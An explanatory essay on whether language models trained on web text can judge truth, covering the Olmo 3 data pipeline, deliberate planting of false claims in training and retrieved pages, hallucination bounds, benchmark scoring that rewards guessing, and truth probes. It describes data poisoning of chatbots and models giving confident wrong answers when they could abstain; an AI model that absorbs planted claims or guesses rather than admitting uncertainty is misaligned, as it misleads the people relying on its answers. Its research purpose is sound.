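# Whether AI systems trained on internet data can judge truth, and what follows when they learn from their own outputs or from planted text

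## How published text reaches a language model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a body of text, called a corpus, that is far too large for anyone to read. The corpus contains trillions of tokens, which are the words and word fragments that software splits text into before training. Most of that text comes from the public web, where anyone can write anything. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions, and many also look up web pages while they answer.

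In an invented example, a local history blog says that a small town's bridge opened in 1911, when it really opened in 1921. Hardly anyone else has written about the bridge. The wrong date can take several routes to a person who asks a chatbot about the bridge, and these differ in how long they take and in what might stop the error.

Commercial developers disclose little about their training data, so the clearest view of these routes comes from models whose makers publish everything. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents how the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, built a family of models, from collecting web text to training the finished assistant. Commercial pipelines may differ, possibly in ways that matter for judging truth, and outsiders mostly cannot check.

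### From the page to the corpus

Programs called crawlers follow links across the web and save copies of the pages they find. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's public archive of such copies. Ettinger and colleagues took 104 of its snapshots, running through the end of 2024. These held 252.6 billion documents, many of them the same page saved at different times. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for Olmo 3's corpus and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb, two other open corpora.

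A saved page is mostly code, menus and clutter, so an extraction program has to pull out the readable text. In *DataComp-LM* (2024), a comparison of ways to build training sets, two extraction tools each raised the resulting models' benchmark score by at least 2.5 points over the plain text that Common Crawl provides. Whether a sentence gets through also depends on where it is on the page. Graf and colleagues found that extraction keeps most reader comments but not automated advertisements, whose content never appears in the text the crawler saves. The wrong date would therefore get through in the blog post or in a comment under it, but not in a banner ad.

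The next step is filtering, which removes most of the web pages. Ettinger and colleagues dropped pages that were on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, were of extreme length, were full of symbols or repeated phrases, or were not in English. That left 38.8 billion documents. Deleting exact copies cut the number to 12.8 billion, and deleting near-copies cut it to just under 10 billion. A classifier, a small program that sorts items by type, then scored each remaining page for quality. The final training mix drew on 3.15 billion web documents, roughly one for every eighty at the start.

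None of these steps tests whether a sentence is true. The team trained the quality classifier using chat exchanges and answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations as examples of good text, and a sample of ordinary web text as examples of bad text. A page that resembles a clear explanation should score well whether or not the explanation is right. Careful sites probably tend to be well written and accurate, so the filter may raise average accuracy, but it cannot tell 1911 from 1921. The team repeated the highest-scoring pages up to seven times in the training mix and discarded the lowest-scoring ones.

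Deleting duplicates makes it harder to make a claim look common simply by copying a page, because a thousand exact copies of the blog post are reduced to one. But the step that removes repeated passages inside documents acts only on stretches of 500 bytes or more, about eighty words of English, so a thousand differently worded pages that all give 1911 would keep the date.

### Training on the corpus

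Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next slightly more likely. The smaller Olmo 3 model was trained on 5.9 trillion tokens this way. Web pages made up 76% of the mix, academic PDFs 14%, computer code 7%, and Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks only 0.04%. Training on the blog's sentence slightly changes the parameters, and so the chance that the model will continue "the bridge opened in" with "1911", but the model does not store the sentence as a record with its source attached.

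The next stage, which Ettinger and colleagues call midtraining, is a shorter run on selected material. Here developers add synthetic data in bulk, meaning text that one model has produced and that is used to train another. Sources labelled synthetic account for about 57% of the run's 100 billion tokens. For one of them, the team had GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, rewrite posts and comments from academic Reddit forums as multiple-choice questions. In a trial run, adding this material raised the score on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, by three points over web text alone. But if a commenter had given the bridge's date as 1911, rewriting could turn that remark into the correct answer of a quiz question and remove the username, the hesitant tone and the reply that disputed it. Graf and colleagues found that most of the planted claims they tracked survived rewriting.

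Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant, using examples, ratings and checked answers. The version of Olmo 3 that writes out its reasoning learned to imitate about 2.25 million sample answers, many of them written by other companies' models. It then trained on pairs of answers, learning to prefer the one from a large model over the one from a much smaller model in the same family. The stronger model's answer is not necessarily the more truthful one, so this training does not directly teach the model which statements are true.

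In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model produced its own answers and received rewards for good ones. For mathematics, programming and following precise instructions, a software verifier compared the answer with a known solution, ran the code or tested whether the answer met the stated constraints. Another language model graded general conversation. Training therefore depended on more than a text's popularity or polish, and running the code is a demanding check on a program. These checks would not catch the wrong date for the bridge, though, because no test suite covers the bridge's history.

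### Reading while answering

Published text reaches a model slowly through training. Olmo 3 came out about a year after its web text was collected, so a page published in between could not have influenced its pretraining. Retrieval is much faster because the system fetches pages or documents when answering a question and adds them to the model's input with the question, without changing the model's parameters.

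OpenAI's instructions to website owners distinguish between collecting pages for training and retrieving them to answer users. Its crawler GPTBot gathers pages that may be used in training, OAI-SearchBot gathers pages for ChatGPT's search results, and ChatGPT-User visits pages in response to users' questions. An owner can allow the search crawler and block the training crawler through robots.txt, a file of instructions for visiting programs, although OpenAI warns that the file may not apply to visits prompted by users. If an owner allows both crawlers, OpenAI may use one copy of a page for both purposes.

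The speed of retrieval also helps show how a false claim got into an answer. *Poisoning AI Training Data*, a post on security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, describes a February 2026 test in which chatbots repeated a journalist's invented hot-dog-eating title within about a day. Although the post's name refers to training data, such a short delay points to search rather than training. Unlike text absorbed in training, a retrieved page comes with its address, so the chatbot can cite it and the user can check it.

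### Back onto the web

Suppose a hotel owner asks a chatbot for some local history and pastes the answer, with the date 1911, onto the hotel's website. Two pages now give the wrong year in different words, and the next crawl collects both. Nothing on the hotel's page shows that its date came from the other one.

The web contains plenty of AI-generated text for models to learn from. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The estimate is based on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026, using software that detects machine-written text and a statistical model that corrects for the software's mistakes. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous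 two years. It was lowest, at 11.6%, on the sites most central to the web's link network, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. It was highest, at 27.5%, on the least central sites, which include those of small businesses and local organisations as well as personal pages, and are where local details such as the history of a small bridge are likely to appear.

The 24% includes pages that a person wrote and a model only revised. It does not measure error, since a machine-written page can be accurate. It also describes the web before filtering, so the share in a finished corpus could be higher or lower.

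### The worry in 2023

Within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Munn, Magee and Arora (2023) argued in *Truth Machines* that a model trained on web text reproduces whatever enough people have posted. They pointed to an experiment in which a model tended to answer with common names such as "America" when the right answer, Namibia, was rare in its training data. Post-training did not reassure them, because OpenAI had refined InstructGPT, a close relative of ChatGPT, using rankings from 40 contractors who had their own ideas of what was true and often disagreed. They concluded that a predictive model "ultimately has no procedure for verification", and that one trained only on European texts from before 1500 would always reproduce the view that the sun circles the earth. That example is perhaps not decisive. Copernicus relied heavily on observations in old books, so it is not obvious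 that the texts ruled out his theory.

Munn and colleagues were mainly concerned with errors that nobody plants. Baldur Bjarnason's essay *The poisoning of ChatGPT*, published in Out of the Software Crisis, dealt with deliberate planting. It reached a wider security audience in May 2023, when Schneier on Security's *On the Poisoning of LLMs* quoted it. Bjarnason argued that people who already build spam sites to climb search rankings would gain far more if a few hundred pages, or even a few dozen, could control a chatbot's answers about a keyword. Laboratory studies had shown that planted training examples could change a model's behaviour, and developers kept their data and defences secret. He had no example of anyone doing this to ChatGPT, but he noted that outsiders would not know if someone had.

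### The argument in three steps

How justified this worry is depends on what a model can do with a false sentence. Independent truth-judging means deciding whether a claim is true by something other than how often, how fluently or by whom it is asserted. Running a program to see whether it sorts a list would qualify, as would reading the date stone on the bridge, but counting web pages would not. A less clear case is a model that rejects the date 1911 because the bridge's engineer was born in 1905. All its evidence is still published text, but it has used reasoning to reject an assertion, so it seems fair to call this a limited kind of independent judging. The reasoning fails if the engineer's birth year is also wrong.

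The strong claim is that language models have no ability to judge truth independently. *In Large Language Models We Trust?*, an opinion column in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, argues that language models have no means of verifying what they generate. A weaker claim is that models have some independent ability to judge truth, but that it fails where published text is the only evidence. The column also supports this claim, arguing that outside corroboration is hard to find when the evidence visible on the internet was already in the training data. A few solid cases of a model checking a claim for itself would refute the strong claim but not the weaker one. The bridge falls under the weaker claim. A person who has never seen the town is not much better placed than a model, except that the person can visit or telephone the archive.

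Put together, the worry is an argument in three steps:

1. Models learn what people say, and have no separate access to what is so.
2. People publish what models write, so model outputs become part of what is said.
3. Therefore publishers, human or machine, decide what models hold true, in the sense of what they will assert when asked.

Models could learn more than what people say, for two reasons. Predicting a vast and contradictory body of text might require a model to keep track of which statements are true. Rewards from verifiers also give it a signal that no publisher controls, at least in fields where software can check answers.

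Given the figures from Visokay and colleagues, few would dispute that model outputs flow back into the web, but later models may not drift away from reality as a result. Models can degrade when they train on model outputs over several generations, which researchers call model collapse. The risk depends largely on whether the new text replaces human writing or is added to it, and on whether anyone checks it first. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately trained on a large amount of model output, and their scores went up.

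"Decide" is a strong word in the conclusion, because a publisher has to get text past the filters or into the search results and then prevail over everyone who publishes the opposite. That looks hopeless for the capital of France, but one blog might be enough for the bridge. Developers also hold part of the power, because they choose the sources, the filters and the rewards. A propagandist doesn't need the loop through model outputs, since planted text works on the first pass if it works at all. But the loop can keep adding sources that appear to confirm a mistake after its author has corrected the page.

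## What learning to predict text teaches about truth

Pretraining minimises a single quantity, the cross-entropy loss:

L(q) = E_{x∼p}[−log q(x)]

Here p is the distribution that the training text comes from, x is a piece of text drawn from it, and q(x) is the probability the model gives to x. The loss is the average, over the corpus, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that appeared. Since q(x) is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it, the loss on x is a sum of penalties, one per token. With natural logarithms, a token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to that sum, and one that it gave 0.01 adds 4.6.

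Nothing in the formula refers to the world outside the text. Suppose nine pages date the bridge to 1911 and one gives the correct year, 1921. A model that assigns a probability of 0.9 to 1911 and 0.1 to 1921 has an average loss of 0.33 on the date. A model that reverses these probabilities has an average loss of 2.08, so further training would push it towards the wrong year. If these ten pages were the only training data, the model that reproduced their proportions would have the lowest possible loss.

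### Why accurate statements have an advantage

A corpus usually contains more than ten bare dates. A newspaper report of the opening might name the mayor who took office in 1920, and a timetable from 1915 might list a ferry at the same crossing. These texts fit 1921 because they all describe the same town. Independent mistakes have no such common cause, so the wrong dates scatter over 1911, 1912 and 1931, and none of them helps to predict anything else. A model with limited capacity could plausibly lower its loss more by learning one consistent account than by memorising each mistake. Arithmetic is a clearer case, because learning the rule for addition helps a model predict any number of correct sums, while memorising a careless mistake helps only where that mistake is repeated.

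A model could also learn to judge accuracy from a source's style. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed that accurate writers share features, and that a model learns to represent these writers as a single "truthful persona". It can then infer from the surrounding text whether such a writer is likely to be speaking. Their experiments with artificial arithmetic data suggested that this works only if the training data has the right structure. This route is a weaker way of judging truth than the first, because it depends on who seems to be making the claim. Like Olmo 3's quality filter, it would favour a careful-looking local history blog whether or not the blog gave the right year.

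In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested the coherence idea by training small models from scratch on corpora with a known rate of error. The main corpus held 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one condition, while in the other a single false rule produced the wrong answer to every problem of a given type.

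If an error can take a dozen forms, a model that copies frequencies may give half its probability to the correct answer and split the other half among the twelve errors. The correct answer then beats each error, even though the model is no more likely to be right than wrong. Krestnikov therefore compared the probability of the correct answer with the combined probability of every error the generator could have produced. On this measure, a model that copies frequencies scores exactly 50%.

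A model with 86 million parameters gave the correct answer 59.0% of the probability against random errors and 48.8% against the single false rule, or 49.3% when the competing answers had the same length. The usual comparison with one sampled error would have put the 59.0% figure at 87.4%. In models with up to 3 billion parameters, the correct answer got roughly 55% to 57% against random errors and 50% against a consistent rule. The correct answer therefore has a modest advantage over random errors, though on the main corpus this advantage was absent in models smaller than 86 million parameters.

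When each correct solution came with four random errors, the model gave the correct answer 36.1% of the probability, well above its 20% share of the solutions. When the errors instead followed a consistent false rule, the model favoured the false answer in 72% of pairs if the rule supplied 60% of the solutions, and in 90% of pairs if it supplied 80%. Krestnikov also found no protection against consistent errors in ordinary prose. Models trained on an equal mix of genuine Wikipedia paragraphs and versions with names consistently replaced, such as every "France" changed to "Japan", favoured the genuine paragraph slightly less than half the time.

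These results come from a single-author preprint that tested small models, mostly on school mathematics. Krestnikov also withdrew his earlier explanation, that training favours whichever system takes less space to describe, after further controls failed to support it. One false rule of a different design lost ground to the correct answer, so consistency doesn't always protect an error. The experiments may also favour falsehood more than the real web does. A propagandist cannot rename France in every atlas, timetable and hotel review, so a false name would contradict a great deal of other text. The web offers less protection against a lie about a battle that few people witnessed, because there is less text to contradict it.

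### Popular misconceptions

Many people can also make the same mistake without coordinating. In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite a popular false answer, for example about whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. They found that the largest models were generally the least truthful, as the training loss would lead us to expect. A larger model fits its training text more closely, including the misconceptions people repeat, whereas small models often gave vague or irrelevant answers that weren't false. These models had mostly learned by prediction alone. Post-training has since reduced this type of error, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues acknowledge in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), so the 2021 result doesn't describe current assistants.

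Current models' performance on the test is harder to judge. Its makers replaced the original multiple-choice format in 2025, after other researchers showed that a small classifier could get nearly the best scores without seeing the questions. The new version pairs one correct answer with one incorrect answer. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) report in *Judging by the Cover* that models now approach the human baseline on this version, but that it has a similar flaw. They built a classifier that uses only six surface features of an answer, such as its length and number of negations, and it picked out correct answers 68.9% of the time. The best score on one public leaderboard in May 2026 was 66.9%. The two figures measure different things, because the leaderboard models saw the questions, but a test is a poor measure of truthfulness if a classifier can do this well using surface features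 alone.

Part of the leak comes from the subject, because the right response to a question about a myth is often a denial. Namjoo and colleagues removed the worst pairs, and on the remaining 476 of 790, the six features did barely better than chance. Free-form answers avoid the problem of paired options but need a grader. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports a baseline of 61.1% on all 817 questions and shows that rewording the grader's instructions moved scores by seven points for the same answers. Small differences between models on TruthfulQA probably mean little.

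Testing a model repeatedly during pretraining shows more directly what prediction teaches. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this with saved versions of Olmo 3. They showed each version some obviously true or false claims, labeled as such, and then asked about claims that sound true but are false, or the reverse. For example, "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury" sounds false but is true. A model that has learned only what sounds true will do badly on such claims.

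Performance jumped up and down between versions saved close together, while scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. The most striking swings came in a related arithmetic test, in which the worked examples have the answers 1, 2 and 3 and the next problem breaks the pattern. The larger Olmo 3 model scored 81% on it after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Wen and colleagues suggest that general methods and shallow shortcuts compete for limited capacity inside the model, and that recent training data determines which prevails. Larger models were steadier but showed the same swings on harder tasks. If their explanation is right, pretraining can produce something that tracks truth, but more pretraining does not guarantee that the model will keep using it.

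### Facts with no pattern

A model cannot use coherence to check a fact that nothing else depends on. A person's name, job and home town do not predict their birthday, and if the date appears only in one obituary, no other page confirms or contradicts it. Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology proved that pretraining on such facts leads models to make false statements even if every sentence in the corpus is true.

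Their proof links writing to a simpler task, telling valid text from invalid text. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible errors, with all the training data drawn from V. The Is-It-Valid test mixes the two. Half of its items come from the training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can serve as a classifier on this test if one counts an item as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Write err_iiv for the share of test items that this classifier gets wrong, and err for the probability that the model produces an error when it generates text. Then:

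err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of two comes from how the classifier can fail. Sometimes the model gives an error a probability above 1/|E|. That error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model generates it at least twice as often as it appears there.

In other cases the model gives a valid text too little probability. Suppose the valid texts below the threshold make up a share b of the training data, and therefore b/2 of the test. A calibrated model gives a total probability of about b to everything below the threshold, and the term δ allows for any difference from b. The valid texts there account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, since there are at most |V| of them and none has more than 1/|E|. The rest must go to errors. Adding the two kinds of failure gives the bound.

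For birthdays the correction terms are small. Each person has two acceptable responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates. So in the version of the bound for questions, the ratio of acceptable to wrong responses is 2/364, or about half a percentage point.

The term δ is a weak measure of calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days they give a 70% chance of rain. Kalai and colleagues show why ordinary pretraining should keep δ small. Suppose we multiply the probabilities of all texts above the threshold by a factor s, then rescale so that all probabilities still sum to one. At s = 1, the slope of the loss has exactly the size δ. If the slope were not close to zero, a slight change in s would reduce the loss, and training would be expected to find that change. Training a model to predict text well therefore also pushes it towards the conditions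 in which it must make errors.

To get a number for birthdays, Kalai and colleagues use the singleton rate, sr. This is the share of training examples whose question the corpus answers exactly once. If the facts are arbitrary and there are N examples, then with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. If 20% of the birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get birthdays wrong at least about 20% of the time.

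The share of birthdays that appear only once is used to estimate how much is missing from the sample, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The model may still get those particular birthdays right. But if a fifth of the birthdays in a sample have come up only once, then roughly a fifth of further draws will concern people whose birthdays have not come up at all, and the model has no information about those birthdays. The guaranteed minimum error rate of about 20% also depends on the size of the sample. With a million examples, the term containing N lowers it by nearly 12 points, and with a hundred million, by about 1.5. The guarantee can't be improved much, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated procedure whose error rate is barely above the singleton rate.

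Kalai and Vempala had proved a narrower result, without questions or the option to abstain, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). In experiments on structured biographical facts, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports fewer hallucinations when fewer facts appeared only once in the training data. Giving some training examples extra weight, to deliberately worsen the model's calibration, cut hallucination by up to 40% without reducing accuracy. Both results are what we would expect from the bound, though fixed-format biographies are close to the theory's assumptions.

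Other errors have different causes. Chatbots have been notorious for inventing academic references, even though these tend to appear on many pages and so should have a low singleton rate. Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to models that represent the material poorly. The same explanation covers spelling puzzles. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably because it receives words as multi-letter tokens. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. The singleton bound also assumes an error-free corpus, so mistakes in the training data, such as the blog's wrong date for the bridge, would add to the errors the bound predicts.

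### Scoring that rewards guesses

The bound applies to pretrained models and does not make hallucination inevitable. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never hallucinate. It would be badly calibrated as a model of text, but post-training does not have to preserve that kind of calibration. The bound therefore does not explain why assistants still make things up, which Kalai and colleagues attribute to the way developers measure progress.

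Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. Under that rule, an answer with a 5% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.05, while "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing is always the better strategy. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that only one gave credit for admitting uncertainty, and that credit was partial. They proposed stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, which is nine points at a threshold of 0.9. An answer with probability c of being right then has an expected score of c − (1 − c)·t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when c is greater than t.

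Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the argument in a later *Nature* paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They asked four commercial models the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark. They then added a safeguard in which the model answered twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they were inconsistent.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard |
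|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The share of wrong answers is the published accuracy minus the published score that deducts one point per wrong answer, so rounding may put it off by a percentage point. The models ran at default settings, so the table is a poor way to rank them. All four date from 2025, and newer models may do better. SimpleQA's questions are obscure, so these figures are not error rates for everyday use.

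The figures show a conflict between accuracy and caution. For GPT-5, the safeguard removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers but would have lowered the model's score by seven points on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers. When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved the score at every penalty tested. This included a penalty of zero, where the instructions told the model to give its best guess and the safeguard picked the better of two answers. The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* reports that, without the safeguard, all four models had negative scores at penalties of three and nine points, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time.

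This half of the argument has weaker support than the half about pretraining. A right-or-wrong score certainly rewards guessing, but it is less clear how much of the remaining hallucination comes from developers chasing such scores. Even a developer who ignored leaderboards would have to teach a model when to abstain, and the negative scores suggest that stating the rule is not enough. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests with unstated penalties have one advantage, since chatbot users rarely specify how sure they want an answer to be. Practice has begun to shift a little. Kalai and colleagues cite a recent "net score" from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which subtracts a point for each wrong answer.

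### The charge of indifference

Some philosophers regard even the word "hallucination" as too generous, because it suggests that a system normally perceives the world and sometimes fails to. *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a 2024 article by Hicks, Humphries and Slater in the journal Ethics and Information Technology, argued that the right word is "bullshit", in the sense Harry Frankfurt gave it in his essay *On Bullshit*. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes the passage in which Frankfurt distinguishes the bullshitter from the liar. A liar misrepresents the facts or his beliefs about them, while a bullshitter, whether or not he says something false, misrepresents what he is doing by presenting himself as informing people when he does not care whether he does.

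Hicks and colleagues apply this to every output of a chatbot, including the correct ones. They argue that such programs "cannot themselves be concerned with truth" and that their designers built them to produce text that looks like a statement of fact. They think the wording matters because policymakers and the public understand a new technology partly through the metaphors that describe it.

One reply is that Frankfurt's concept doesn't fit. Bullshit in his sense requires someone with an aim to conceal, and Springer Nature Communities' *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects that a language model is not an agent at all. According to the post, the danger is the appearance of expertise without logical grounding. Hicks and colleagues can answer the objection because they distinguish "hard" bullshit, which involves an intention to mislead, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern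 for truth. A system with no concerns would seem to meet the soft definition trivially. But so would a thermometer, and that doesn't make its readings less trustworthy. It is more useful to ask whether a model's outputs reliably depend on what is true.

The cross-entropy loss doesn't depend on whether the text is true, as the example of the ten pages shows, but that isn't enough to establish the charge that the trained model's outputs don't depend on truth either. A model that has learned to add gives correct sums because they are correct, in the sense that if it had been given different numbers, it would have given the correct sum of those. The SimpleQA experiment also provides some evidence that models' outputs aren't completely independent of truth. In all four models, comparing two answers removed a much larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones, so the models' own outputs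 contained information about which answers to trust.

That information is limited, as the rest of the evidence would suggest. Guesses about an obscure date vary, so a second attempt exposes them. An error that the training text repeats consistently would tend to come out the same both times and pass the check. For isolated facts, Hicks and colleagues' description can look quite accurate. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn.

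## Whether models mark true statements internally

Kalai and colleagues compared two answers, a method that uses only what a model writes. With an open model, whose parameters anyone can download, researchers can also examine the numbers that the model computes while it reads. If these numbers differ systematically between true and false statements, the model may hold information about truth that its answers don't show.

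### How a probe works

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. The version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters has 32 layers, with 4,096 numbers per token in each. A probe is a simple classifier that takes these numbers as its input. To build one for truth, a researcher collects statements with known answers, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Chicago is in Canada". The researcher runs each through the model and saves the activations at the last token, usually the full stop, because by then the model can draw on the whole sentence. The probe then computes:

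p = σ(w · (h − μ))

Here h is the list of activations for one statement, μ is the average of these lists over all the training statements, and w is a list of weights. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, which is used as the probability that the statement is true. Fitting the probe means choosing w, without changing the language model.

The simplest choice of w is the average activations for true statements minus the average for false ones. Suppose a model had only two activations, which averaged (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 2) for an equal number of false ones. Then w is (2, −1) and μ is (2, 1.5). A new statement with activations (2.8, 1.1) gives 2 × 0.8 + (−1) × (−0.4) = 2, and σ(2) is 0.88, so the probe classifies it as true. If the probe keeps classifying new statements correctly, researchers call w a truth direction.

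A probe should be tested on new topics, because one trained only on statements about cities may have learned something specific to cities. Researchers therefore test it on statements about chemical elements or Spanish vocabulary. They often report AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score near 0 means the probe almost always ranks the false statement higher.

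### Searching without labels

A probe trained on labelled statements can learn only from labels that people are able to supply. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. They took yes-or-no questions and wrote each one out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". Their method, contrast-consistent search, then looked for a direction that minimised this loss, averaged over the pairs:

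[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term penalises the probe when its probabilities for a statement and its negation don't add up to one. The second penalises the uninformative answer of 0.5 for both. Before the search, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average activations of the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and did the same for the "No" versions, so that the probe could not simply detect the final word.

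Across ten datasets and five models, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. In another test, starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions cut the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy stayed above 80%. This suggested that the model internally represented correct answers that it did not give. But Burns and colleagues noticed that correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the drop may have come from the unfamiliar format rather than the false answers.

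A more serious problem with the loss is that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy it perfectly, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. For example, a probe could give "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 for every question with an even number of letters, and do the reverse for every other question. Both terms of the loss would then be zero, although the probe has nothing to do with truth. The team, at Google DeepMind, also ran experiments to test whether the search finds such probes in practice, which the proof doesn't show.

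Farquhar and colleagues asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The unsupervised probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of them sorted the prompts by the added word. In a second experiment, the prompt included the opinion of a character named Alice, and the probes' outputs matched her opinion. In a third, the prompt explained that Alice always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half the contrast-consistent probes then matched her answers about companies while staying accurate on other topics. Farquhar and colleagues warn that in the second experiment the probes may have detected only whether two words in the prompt matched, which wouldn't require any representation of Alice's beliefs.

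Probes trained with labels did well throughout, so the information about the reviews was still there, but the unsupervised methods had found whatever varied most. Labels are therefore hard to do without, which limits the use of probes on questions that people cannot answer and so cannot label.

### The trouble with "not"

Training a classifier on labelled statements doesn't guarantee that it finds a truth direction either. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested the method of Burns and colleagues and an earlier classifier that used labels, and found that both failed "in very basic ways". The classifier that used labels, for instance, did badly on statements containing the word "not". Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that such methods would probably fail for conceptual reasons even if models have beliefs. They don't claim that models lack beliefs,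 and in their summary on the forum LessWrong, *still no lie detector for llms*, they call recent arguments for that view misguided.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a direction that would still work after such changes, using simple, uncontroversial statements and Meta's Llama 2 models. They fitted probes on sentences such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and the matching "smaller than" sentences, then tested them on statements about what Spanish words mean in English. Accuracy was above 95% in the models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters. The wording of the sentences cannot explain this, because a classifier that *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained on the words alone scored 49% on the same transfer, against 97% for the probes.

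The probes need to be trained on both kinds of comparison, though. *How High Is 0.6?* reports that when the training set contained only "larger than" sentences, the 13-billion-parameter model's probe scored 7% on "smaller than" sentences and the larger model's scored 55%. The 7% suggests that the smaller model's probe had learned whether the first number was bigger, which gives the wrong answer for "smaller than" sentences.

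Marks and Tegmark also checked whether their probes merely detected likely text. Negated sentences help test this because a model is likely to continue "The city of Paris is not in" with "France", which makes the sentence false. In the negated Spanish sentences, truth had a correlation of −0.89 with the probability that the largest model gave the text. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on data of this kind, so the truth probes must have used something other than likelihood.

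Finally, they changed the activations. They showed a model two labelled statements and a third without a label, shifted the third's activations along the truth direction, and measured how far the model's "true" or "false" verdict moved. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model became as confident as it would be about a statement of the opposite kind. With the best direction for the 13-billion-parameter model, false statements moved 0.85 of the way towards "true", and true ones 0.97 of the way towards "false". The model therefore seems to use this information. But a direction from the probes for likely text also produced shifts of 0.70 and 0.54, so a large shift is not strong evidence that a direction represents truth.

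### Capable models and simple facts

Later researchers have tried to establish when a model has a consistent direction for truth. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attributed probes' failures on negated statements more to the models than to the probes. They trained four kinds of probe on positive statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. A probe passed if its AUROC was above 0.5, a lenient threshold because random guessing scores 0.5.

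| Model | Topics on which the probes passed |
|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion, with post-training | 6 of 6 |

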